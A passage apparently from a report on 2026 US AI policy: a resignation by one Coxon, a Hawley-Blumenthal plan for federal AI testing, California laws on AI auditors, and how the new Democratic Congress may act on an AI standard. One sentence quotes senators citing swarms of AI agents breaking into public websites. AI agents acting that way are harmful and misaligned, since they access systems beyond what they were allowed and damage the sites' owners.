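It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a vote on their plan for a federal program to test AI systems. In their letter, they said that swarms of AI agents breaking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts". Newsom signed two laws on independent AI evaluators and auditors on September 9, a day after Coxon resigned, but the legislature had already passed them, so they were not a response to the resignation.

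According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), AI was rarely the main issue in the elections, but Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In September, many Democrats were already describing AI as a job for the next Congress, and Representative Joe Morelle wanted it to be "one of our top priorities". If Coxon's decade ends with 2030, waiting from September until January uses up about four of the 52 months left. As of early December, a federal AI standard was still only a possibility for the new Congress, and any bill it passes will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to become law.
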